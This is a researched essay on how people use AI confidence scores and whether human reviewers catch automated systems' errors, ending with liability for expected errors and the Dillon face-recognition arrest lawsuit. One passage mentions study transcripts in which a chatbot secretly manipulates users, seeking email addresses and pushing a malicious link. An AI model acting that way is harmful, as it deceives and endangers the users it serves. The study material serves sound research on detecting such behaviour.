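Sensitivity can even matter more than accuracy. An ideal reader would follow the system whenever its chance of being right, given the confidence score, is at least as high as her own. Take a reader who is right 55 per cent of the time, whatever the system answers. If the system is right 66 per cent of the time and its confidence score is uninformative, she should always follow it, and will be right 66 per cent of the time. A system that is right only 55 per cent of the time but has perfect sensitivity would help her more. She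 could follow it in the 55 per cent of cases where it is right and use her own judgement in the other 45, for a total of

0.55 + 0.45 × 0.55 ≈ 0.80.

Li and Steyvers tested this on 110 people recruited online in the United States. Each person watched 100 three-second animations of falling dots in four colours and chose the most common colour in each. After giving an answer and saying how confident they were, they saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence score and could change their mind. They then learned the correct answer. Each person worked with one of five assistants.

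| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's sensitivity (AUC) | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

Among people whose assistant was right 66 per cent of the time, those with a more sensitive assistant did better. The 55 per cent assistant with near-perfect sensitivity helped people significantly more than the first three assistants in the table, although it was less accurate. An ideal reader with that assistant would have scored about 81 per cent. The participants scored 78, so they got most of the available benefit. They did this without anyone explaining the confidence score to them, but they had 100 rounds to learn how useful it was.

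### When showing the number helped

Earlier research found less benefit from displaying confidence scores. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict a stranger's income with a model's help. People adjusted their trust to the model's confidence score, but their decisions did not become more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggested that readers also need information the model lacks. This fits the calculation above, since a low confidence score is useful only to a reader who can do better than the system in those cases.

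*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared a display of probabilities with other kinds of help on two tasks. In one experiment, 100 people tried to find the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. One group of 20 had no AI help. The other four groups saw an AI's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the answer, or the AI's probability for each possible answer. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles in each of these four groups.

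People without help solved 24.6 per cent of the puzzles. Those who saw probabilities solved 60.5 per cent, the most of any group, but the four groups with AI help did not differ significantly from each other. Nearly all of the improvement came from the AI's answer itself. When the AI was wrong, people who saw probabilities solved 37.5 per cent of the puzzles, while people who read explanations solved 16.2 per cent. With groups of 20, this difference could be due to chance, and the test across the four groups narrowly missed significance.

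The probabilities contained information that people did not use, and people's larger mistake in this task was to distrust the AI's correct answers. After the experiment, Cohen and colleagues tested a simple rule on the results. It accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI's two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the person's answer. The rule would have solved 69.5 per cent of the puzzles. The improvement came entirely from puzzles the AI got right, where people had followed the AI 75.8 per cent of the time and the rule would have raised that to 95 per cent. On the puzzles the AI got wrong, the rule would have done slightly worse than people did.

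The other task used verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test. It had 80 participants, again in groups of 20, and the AI was again right on six questions in ten. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5 per cent right, and those who also saw probabilities got 47 per cent. Both groups would have done better by always following the AI. People who read an AI-generated explanation got 72.5 per cent right, significantly more than any other group, including the one that read explanations by human experts.

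The difference may arise because readers can check a verbal argument step by step but can't check a number that way. But the probabilities came from different models, which makes the tasks hard to compare. The probabilities in the logic task may have separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. Without knowing their sensitivity, we can't tell whether readers failed to use good information or sensibly ignored bad information.

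### How certainty affects the reader

An operator's own confidence also affects how she uses a score. Cohen and colleagues studied this in a smaller experiment with 27 people and the same type of visual puzzle. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then read an explanation or saw a heatmap. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 at each stage. When the AI disagreed with them, each additional point of initial confidence reduced the odds that they would switch to its answer by about 42 per cent. A person who started two points more confident than another had about a third of the other's odds of switching.

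This would be sensible if confident people were usually right, but participants gave their own first answers an average confidence of 3.66 out of 5, and only 37 per cent of those answers were correct. The AI's answer raised their accuracy to 49.8 per cent and left their confidence almost unchanged. The explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81, while accuracy fell slightly to 48.8 per cent.

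Displayed confidence can have a similar effect. *As Confidence Aligns* (Jingshu Li and colleagues, 2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's stated confidence, and that this shift could last after the AI stopped giving advice. Telling people immediately whether each decision was correct weakened the effect. An investigator who sees a high score before comparing the two faces herself may therefore feel sure because of the score, while believing she is relying on her own eyes.

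In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) studied how people read the certainty that language models express in words. Participants read a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, together with its explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, a probability taken from the model itself. With the model's usual explanations, people overestimated its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. The internal confidence contained useful information about the model's errors that the usual wording did not convey. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect it, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from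 wrong ones.

In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (2024), Jingshu Li and colleagues found that people made worse use of an AI when its confidence scores were too high or too low, and had trouble detecting the problem. Telling them the scores were off helped them detect it, but they then trusted the AI too little, and their decisions did not improve.

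However, calibrated scores do not always lead to the best decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) reported in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that people sometimes decided better when the display overstated the AI's confidence. If people tend to ignore good advice, as they did with the visual puzzles, exaggeration can lead them to follow that advice more often. This would be risky in police work, where someone who later reads the file may take the exaggerated number at face value.

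### From dots and puzzles to police and clinical work

In all of these experiments, somebody knew the right answer, and on the multiple-choice tasks it was always among the options. But a police search may return a list of candidates that doesn't include the culprit, because his photograph isn't in the database, and choosing the best candidate is then a mistake. The experiments also gave people little choice but to accept a doubtful answer or give their own, whereas a detective can call a suspect's employer and a doctor can order another test. A low confidence score may therefore be more useful in practice than in the laboratory, if it prompts such a check.

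The experiments with dots and puzzles also counted every mistake equally. A doctor who fears missing a cancer may rightly act on a result that is probably a false alarm, but someone judging her only by accuracy would call this overreliance. Most participants were ordinary volunteers, and their mistakes had no serious consequences. We can't tell from these results whether professional experience would make people better at reading a score or only more confident in their reading.

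Feedback may be the largest difference between Li and Steyvers's participants and police officers. The participants learned the right answer within moments, and most of the assistants gave them about 34 wrong answers in 100. At Western Australia's rate of eight errors in 209 alerts, an officer who handles ten alerts has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no errors. An officer who requests searches for unknown suspects may wait far longer to learn that a match was wrong, as the Jacksonville police did with Richardson, and may never find out if another force or a court discovers the mistake.

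## Do human reviewers catch a system's errors?

An operator who understands a score can still follow it when it is wrong or reject it when it is right. Agencies often defend automated decisions by pointing out that a person checks each one, as British police chiefs did with face recognition. Whether the check helps depends on how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how readily they override the system.

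### When review adds errors

Suppose a system recommends whether to pay or refuse each of 200 claims, and 4 of its recommendations are wrong. A reviewer catches half of these and wrongly overrides 3 per cent of the other 196. She corrects 2 errors and adds about 6, so about 8 claims end up wrong instead of 4. Her accuracy is high, at 96 per cent, but lower than the 98 per cent the system achieved alone.

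If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of wrong outputs she catches, and f the share of right outputs she overrides, then review reduces the number of errors only if

h × e > f × (1 − e).

If 2 per cent of a system's outputs are wrong and a reviewer catches half of them, she reduces the total number of errors only if she overrides less than about 1 per cent of the correct outputs. If she overrides 3 per cent of them and still catches half the errors, her review helps only when more than about 5.7 per cent of outputs are wrong. These figures assume that there are only two possible decisions and that all errors are equally bad. If the errors she corrects do more than about three times as much harm as the ones she adds, her review is worthwhile even when only 2 per cent of outputs are wrong and she overrides 3 per cent of the correct ones.

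Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study people looking for faint signals, separates the reviewer's ability from her readiness to act. Imagine that each output strikes her as more or less suspicious, and that she overrides those above some level of suspicion. On the bell-curve assumption that Li and Steyvers made for confidence scores, their measure d, the distance between the curves for right and wrong outputs, follows from her two rates:

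d = Φ⁻¹(h) − Φ⁻¹(f),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. The reviewer in the example has a d of about 1.88, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.91, so she separates right from wrong quite well. The table shows what would happen if she kept that ability but changed how readily she overrides.

| Share of right outputs she overrides | Wrong outputs caught, of 4 | Right outputs overridden, of 196 | Errors after review |
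|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 | 39.2 | 39.8 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| 1% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.7 |

The reviewer makes the fewest errors when she overrides almost nothing, and even then she barely improves on the system. In the last row, she overrides about one output in 300. An auditor who saw that rate might suspect that she wasn't reading the files, but couldn't tell from the rate alone.

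### Clinicians with a mistaken adviser

People who work with automated advice can err by following it when it is wrong, or by missing a problem that the system failed to flag. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a definition of automation bias in which the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues call the first a commission error and the second an omission error.

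In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) studied 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals. Each clinician read 200 knee scans for a torn ligament twice, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, at least two weeks apart. Of the errors they made with the AI's help, 45.5 per cent were commission errors, in which the AI was wrong and the clinician had given the right diagnosis without it.

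That percentage is large mainly because the clinicians made few errors in total, so it doesn't prove that they were poor reviewers. With the AI's help, they made 290 errors in 8,000 readings, and 132 of these fitted the description. Their accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. The published proportions imply that the AI alone was right about 91 per cent of the time, so the clinicians and the AI did better together than either did alone.

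When the AI was wrong, clinicians still reached the right diagnosis about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent when they read the same scans without it. When the AI was right, they ended up wrong in less than 1 per cent of readings. The AI's wrong answers don't account for the whole drop, because clinicians sometimes read a scan differently the second time. In about 0.8 per cent of all readings, they changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one even though the AI was wrong.

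The AI misled specialists in sports medicine 1.6 times each on average, and clinicians from outside the field 4.5 times. The second group also gained most from the AI, and their accuracy rose from 79.0 to 95.5 per cent. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them. Two of the researchers worked for a medical AI company, and the clinicians worked without patients present.

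*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes another experiment from the same period, with a much worse result. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

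Neither experiment reflects current technology, and Dratsch's used no real AI. Both are still useful evidence about reviewers, though a radiologist who has used a real product for a year may treat it differently from one who has just seen ten correct suggestions.

### Two experiments from 2026

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested human review where it might be expected to matter most, on questions that the language model GPT-5-mini answered with the least confidence. The questions covered reading comprehension, facts, science, logic and the detection of deceptive chatbots. The model got 46 of the 122 questions in the final test right and 76 wrong. The participants were paid online fact-checkers. Some answered alone, while others saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each.

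On the 46 questions the model got right, the suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5 to 60.9 per cent. On the 76 it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3 to 24.6 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, people still adopted a suggestion 61 per cent of the time.

Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but their figures fit underreliance almost as well. People who saw the model's suggestions gave wrong answers on 39 per cent of the questions that the model had right. Over 366 judgements, they corrected the model about 56 times and replaced its right answer with a wrong one about 54 times. Their accuracy was therefore 38.3 per cent, compared with 37.7 per cent for the model alone.

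The suggestions also didn't make people worse on the questions the model got wrong. Working alone, they had answered fewer than one in five of these correctly, so they probably lacked the knowledge to catch most of the mistakes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that experts might have done much better on the science questions.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans without relevant expertise to grant or deny parole. Participants judged profiles based on real criminal records from the COMPAS data, which show who later reoffended. The names, faces and other personal details had been reassigned. Participants were right 60.2 per cent of the time without AI help and 59.4 per cent of the time when they saw an AI recommendation. They agreed with the recommendation in 58.9 per cent of cases.

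By design, the recommendations were right exactly half the time. This makes it possible to recover both measures of review from the two published averages:

h = accuracy − agreement + 0.5 and f = 1.5 − accuracy − agreement.

The participants caught about 51 per cent of the wrong recommendations and rejected about 32 per cent of the right ones. If they had ignored the advice and decided as they did alone, they would have caught about 60 per cent of the wrong ones and rejected about 40 per cent of the right ones. The advice was no more accurate than a coin toss, so ignoring it would have been sensible, but nobody had told the participants this.

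Daish and colleagues also tried showing participants a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. Agreement with the AI fell only to 56.6 per cent, which could be chance. They report a larger effect on fairness. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and on white candidates was 26.6 points without AI, 16.7 with AI, and 11.1 with both AI and the chart. But participants made 8 decisions in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third, and gaps based on fewer decisions tend to be larger by chance. Participants who were right 60 per cent of the time regardless of the candidate's race would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. Chance alone could therefore account for the whole trend, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation beforehand that the differing numbers of decisions wouldn't matter.

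| Reviewers | Outputs that were wrong | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians reading knee scans (Wang) | 9% | 67% | 0.7% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch) | 30% | 46% | 18% |
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch) | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Lay participants, parole (Daish) | 50% | 51% | 32% |
| Online fact-checkers, hard questions (Xu) | 62% | 25% | 39% |

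The tasks offered different numbers of possible answers, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, only Wang's clinicians would improve a system that was wrong 2 per cent of the time. At the rates in any other row, reviewers would add far more errors than they removed. Real reviewers of such a system would probably learn to override it less often, but they would then catch fewer of its errors.

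Attempts to help people catch a system's errors have had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people accept good AI advice and reject bad advice. Changes such as adding explanations helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices. JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises an earlier trial in which hospital clinicians made less accurate diagnoses when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. Explanations of the kind commonly used for medical images did not prevent this.

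### Good advice that people ignore

Reviewers also lose accuracy by trusting a system too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave professional radiologists an AI's probabilities for various conditions on chest X-rays. On average, the probabilities did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses, although the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

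Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines all the evidence correctly. The radiologists gave the AI's probability too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same image. An officer who counts a face match and a line-up identification as separate evidence makes the same mistake, because both may rest on the same resemblance.

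These radiologists worked with an older model, but *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found the same pattern in an online fact-checking experiment. People gave too little weight to the AI's predictions, more because they were overconfident in their own judgement than because they distrusted the AI. They also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, so people can give a system too little weight and still check it less carefully.

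*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis, pooled 370 results from experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve accuracy where people were better than the AI and reduce it where the AI was better. The technology in these experiments is mostly out of date, but in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone built a version of the meta-analysis that adds new studies as they appear, and it gives the same two average results.

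So an agency that gives its officials a useful system can expect them to make better decisions. If it already has an accurate system and adds officials to check it, the average result suggests that accuracy will fall, though Wang's clinicians were an exception. Much depends on whether the human or the system is better at the task. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation of clinical decisions, hiding the model's doubtful predictions helped only when the human was the better judge.

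### Child-welfare screeners and judges

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors at work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse, with the help of a tool that turns predictions about a family into a score from 1 to 20. For a time, the tool showed wrong scores because a technical fault caused some of the data to be miscalculated. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out the correct scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

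The screeners didn't know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records, so a wrong score could conflict with something they knew. The study is limited because De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with correctly calculated ones, not with what happened to the children. Even a correctly calculated score can be a poor guide to a child's safety.

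*Better Together?*, a later study by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills (2025), reports a randomised trial in which some child-protection teams saw an algorithm's score and others did not. Children whose cases went to teams with the score had fewer hospital visits for injuries. This shows that the score improved the teams' decisions, but not whether the teams caught its errors.

Judges who see risk scores before deciding on bail have a less encouraging record. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider these scores. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Megan Stevenson, 2018) found that judges released slightly more defendants at first, then gradually returned towards their earlier practices. Missed court dates and new arrests did not fall. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Alex Albright, 2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation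 for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how well each judge's overrides of an algorithm worked out. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better. An average over all judges would hide this minority, and a ban on overrides would also stop the judges who improve on the algorithm.

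In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Seeing a risk assessment did not make a judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, but automatically following the assessment would have made them worse.

### What the successful reviewers had

Reviewers seem to do best when they have relevant information that the system lacks. The Allegheny screeners, for example, had information from the phone call. Angelova and colleagues found signs that the successful judges made better use of information the algorithm lacked, while the others overreacted to striking events. In Agarwal's experiment, giving radiologists the patient's clinical history improved their diagnoses, but giving them the AI's probabilities did not. A reviewer who sees only the features that went into the score can improve on it only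 by making a better prediction from the same information.

Reviewers may also catch a system's errors by noticing things it misses in the same material. In transcripts where a chatbot was secretly manipulating a user, Xu and colleagues found that people caught social tricks, such as attempts to get an email address, while the model caught technical ones, such as suspicious links. But over the full test of 952 questions, the model was wrong on 31.1 per cent, and the majority of unaided people was right on only 8.9 per cent where the model was wrong, so unaided people would have corrected fewer than three in ten of its errors.

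A system can also leave out information a reviewer needs when it presents a case. In another part of the experiment, the model split each question into smaller ones and passed those it was unsure about to people. In one transcript, a chatbot tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation ostensibly about gardening. The model turned this transcript into ten questions about gardening, none of which were about whether the chatbot was behaving suspiciously. In this part of the experiment, the final answer to every question about deception was wrong.

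A reviewer also needs time to use what she knows. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-assisted hiring, found that people's decisions were affected by how intensively they verified the system's advice. In Wang's study, non-specialists spent 16.1 seconds on a scan without the AI and 8.9 seconds with it, while specialists took under nine seconds either way. The AI might have drawn the non-specialists' attention to the right diagnosis, or they might have stopped looking for themselves. Their accuracy rose so much that the first explanation must be true in many cases, but they were also the group the AI misled most often.

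Both problems also occur when a system gives a plain message instead of a probability. In an early experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students watch gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students without an automated aid responded to 97 per cent of events, while students with one responded to only 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites findings that clinicians accepted about a quarter of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed an irregular rhythm, and that false alerts in prescribing software led to more prescribing errors.

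Errors are harder to catch when they are rare, whatever the kind of system. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), in which people looked for a tool among other objects, much as airport staff screen bags. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people could still tell the images apart just as well but had become less ready to report a tool, like a reviewer moving down the rows of the first table.

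This suggests that laboratory studies may overestimate how many errors reviewers catch in practice. In the experiments described here, between 9 and 62 per cent of the outputs were wrong, compared with 3.8 per cent of Western Australia's face recognition alerts and 0.5 per cent of London's. Wolfe and colleagues found a partial remedy. After short bursts of practice in which tools were common and feedback was immediate, people still caught more of the tools when they became rare again. An agency could do something similar by mixing cases with known errors into its reviewers' work, as long as it removed them before anyone acted on them.

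### What changes when the output is a probability

A reviewer who sees a probability can in principle concentrate on the doubtful cases. After Dratsch's experiment, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) listed showing each output's probability as a possible safeguard. In Wang's study, the screen showed clinicians how reliable each diagnosis was, and the researchers had warned them about low-confidence diagnoses. Yet in part of the uncertain range, the clinicians were less accurate with the AI than without it. No clinicians were shown the diagnosis without the confidence figure, so we can't tell whether the display prevented any errors.

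Probabilities also make it harder for reviewers to learn from outcomes. When a surgeon opens a knee and sees whether the ligament is torn, the clinician who read the scan can find out whether she read it correctly. A judge who releases a defendant against the advice of a risk tool learns only whether the defendant was arrested again, and a risk of 30 per cent is consistent with either result.

Suppose she does this for 20 defendants, all with an estimated risk of 30 per cent, because she thinks their real risk is about half that. She should see about three new arrests if her estimate is right and about six if the tool's is. But even if the tool's estimate is right, there is an 11 per cent chance of three or fewer, so 20 outcomes may not show which estimate was more accurate. When she instead detains people whom the tool rated as safe, she gets no feedback, as a lender gets none about the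 applicants it refuses.

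## Who is responsible when a system errs as often as expected?

When neither a system nor its reviewers prevent a mistake, the person harmed will want somebody to answer for it. Suppose a company sells an agency a system that is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, and says so. The agency puts 1,000 cases through it, and 20 of the results are wrong. Twenty people have lost money, lost a job or spent a night in a cell, although the company supplied what it promised and the agency knew what it was buying.

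If a new car's brakes fail, the failure itself suggests a fault, because this almost never happens. One wrong output from this system does not suggest a fault, because some errors are expected, and even 28 errors in 1,000 could be due to chance. Everyone involved could have predicted roughly how many people the system would harm, but not which ones.

### Robert Dillon's lawsuit

Face recognition software returned Robert Dillon, a Florida man, as a "93% match" in a child-luring case 300 miles from his home. His lawyers give their account in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in federal court on 13 July.

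In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. A police officer photographed the security footage on a computer screen with his phone. Scott O'Connell, the investigator, sent pictures of the suspect to other agencies. Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through face recognition software and emailed back the 93 per cent result. Dillon's lawyers believe Walters did not mention the poor quality of the pictures or how many other candidates the search had returned.

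O'Connell telephoned Dillon, who told him that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The restaurant's manager, who had described the suspect as a regular customer, picked Dillon out of six photographs. Licence plate readers had no record of Dillon's two vehicles in the county around the date of the incident. When O'Connell applied for an arrest warrant, he included the 93 per cent result and said that the manager had picked Dillon. According to the lawyers, he left out the phone call, the licence plate search and the manager's description of the suspect as a regular. A judge signed the warrant, and Dillon spent a night in jail in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the case about two months later.

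Dillon claims that O'Connell and Walters had him arrested without probable cause, the reasonable grounds that an arrest requires. He is also suing the city of Jacksonville Beach and the sheriff of Jacksonville, T.K. Waters. To hold an American local government liable in such a case, he has to show that its own policies or lack of training caused the violation of the Constitution. Showing that it employed the officer responsible is not enough. If he relies on poor training, he must show that the government was deliberately indifferent to the risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. His lawyers point to a police policy that called face recognition results "strictly investigative leads" but did not explain how to check one. They also cite a 2015 case in which the sheriff's office arrested a man after a low-confidence result from a poor photograph. Dillon is seeking damages and a court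 order requiring better policies and training.

The first version of the lawsuit, ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), also named the sheriff of Pinellas County as a defendant. The sheriff's office operates FACES, a face database that at least 196 Florida agencies could search in 2022. The lawyers argued that FACES returns candidates whether or not the suspect is in the database, so false positives are "a guaranteed mathematical consequence" of searching for someone who isn't. By this argument, expecting errors counts against the operator, because it had every reason to warn the agencies that used its results. The amended complaint, without giving a reason, drops the sheriff and no longer names FACES as the system that Walters searched.

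Pinellas had already said publicly that "facial recognition results are never 'matches'" and that liability for treating one as probable cause "rests solely with any officer who did so". It called the arrest "a people problem", according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*, and pointed to an agreement that requires Jacksonville Beach to send officers for training before they use the system. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office said it could not comment on pending litigation, according to Action News Jax's *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest*. A year earlier, Waters had said he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as probable cause. The Jacksonville Beach police responded that they submit all warrant requests to the State Attorney's Office,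 which alone decides whether to go ahead.

Pinellas and Waters both place responsibility on the investigating officer, and his department places it on the prosecutors, whom American law largely protects from lawsuits over such decisions. These are statements to the press, and the arguments in court may differ. When Dillon's lawyers filed the amended complaint, no court had ruled on whether anyone was liable.

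Pinellas has a point, because software that ranks faces by likeness has not malfunctioned when it returns a lookalike. But if no result is ever a match, no result can be a false match either, and whoever reads the results is then responsible for every error. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a similar argument from SCHUFA, which claimed that it only supplied information to banks. The arrest is also distinct from the error that everyone expected, which was a wrong candidate. That error led to the arrest because of what people did with the result, and the lawsuit is about what they did.

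### Fifteen known arrests

The ACLU counts 15 known cases in which American police wrongly arrested someone after relying on an incorrect face recognition result. The cases include those of Dillon and Jalil Richardson, and in more than half, a witness picked the wrong person from a set of photographs. News4JAX (2026) reports "more than two dozen" cases since 2019 and attributes that number to Dillon's lawyers, but their own filing gives 15, so the lower number is better documented.

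A later case shows how much the count depends on its definition. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested a supermarket manager after running a face search on photographs that a sex offender had sent to an undercover officer. The software found the right face, but the offender had copied the photographs from the manager's Facebook page. The case therefore belongs in a count of wrongful arrests after face searches, but not in a count of false matches.

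Fifteen cases have become public, some only after years. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, and the first public reports appeared in April 2026. People can't report that a face search was wrong if they never learn of it, and in another case, according to the ACLU of Florida, an Orlando officer concealed the search when he applied for a warrant.

The true number could be much higher. A 2016 Georgetown University study reported that FACES ran 8,000 searches a month. At that volume, that system alone would cause about ten wrongful arrests a year if one search in 10,000 led to one, and about one a decade if the rate were one in a million. The fifteen known cases nationwide don't show which rate is closer to the truth.

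### Is anyone responsible for an expected error?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The Responsibility Gap* that we normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because they can control it and predict what it will do. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither could have predicted, and then it seems unfair to blame either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

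His argument fits single errors better than error rates. Perhaps nobody could have known that a system would misjudge a particular applicant. But if its provider measured an error rate of 2 per cent in testing, both provider and deployer could predict about 20 errors in every 1,000 similar cases. They also controlled that number, since they could have changed the threshold or not used the system.

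In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system is often wrongly blamed for its failures, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes, although the automation had left them little practice at flying by hand.

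Reviewers of scores can also be expected to make some errors. The clinicians in Wang's knee-scan experiment were unusually good reviewers, yet they still missed about a third of the AI's errors. An agency that blames an official for missing one treats her expected error as a personal failing but the software's as nobody's fault. Ben Green has argued that policies requiring human oversight let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the results, and *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites his argument with approval.

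O'Connell fits this description only in part. Pinellas blamed him, but he is also accused of leaving out evidence that could have cleared Dillon, and no software required him to do that. He also seems to have faced few consequences, since his department promoted him to corporal six weeks after prosecutors dropped the case.

One reply to Matthias is that most of the relevant decisions are ordinary ones. Somebody at the agency set the threshold, decided to stop payments before anyone had checked the flags, and gave each official a certain number of files a day. The agency can explain these choices and try to defend them without knowing why the software scored one claimant as it did. In a related argument, Helen Nissenbaum (1996) warned in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* that if people come to see bugs as a natural hazard, they stop asking whether a more careful developer would have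 produced fewer.

This reply closes most of the gap for organisations, but it doesn't cover cases in which every choice was reasonable. A town council that sets a speed limit of 50 km/h knows that more people will die than at 30. Residents can ask the council to justify the limit, and it may have a good answer, but that answer doesn't help people who were hit by a car and may still need money.

### Negligence

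A court that decides a negligence claim asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm.

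The invented agency flagged 585 claims, 495 of them honest. Suppose it stops payment on every flagged claim while it investigates, and this costs each honest claimant £300. Phoning a flagged claimant first would cost £10 per call and would spare a third of them that loss. Then B is £10 and P × L is £100, so the agency is negligent if it doesn't call, even if its system makes exactly as many errors as forecast. To defend itself, the agency has to show that it could not have prevented the errors at a reasonable cost, not just that it expected them. If it can show this, it was not negligent, and the claimants bear the remaining losses.

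Even a careless agency may avoid liability, because the claimant must usually also prove that the carelessness caused her loss. Suppose a careful agency would have made 20 errors in 1,000 cases and a careless one makes 30. The carelessness harmed ten people, but nobody can tell which ten. Each of the 30 has a one-in-three chance of being among them. A civil court requires a probability above one in two, so all 30 claims fail and the agency pays nothing. A claimant relying on such figures alone could win only if carelessness had more than doubled the number of errors.

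This calculation assumes that the careful agency would have misjudged 20 of the same 30 people. But equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people, and so can a careful agency and a careless one. If the careful agency's 20 errors would all have concerned other people, the carelessness harmed all 30.

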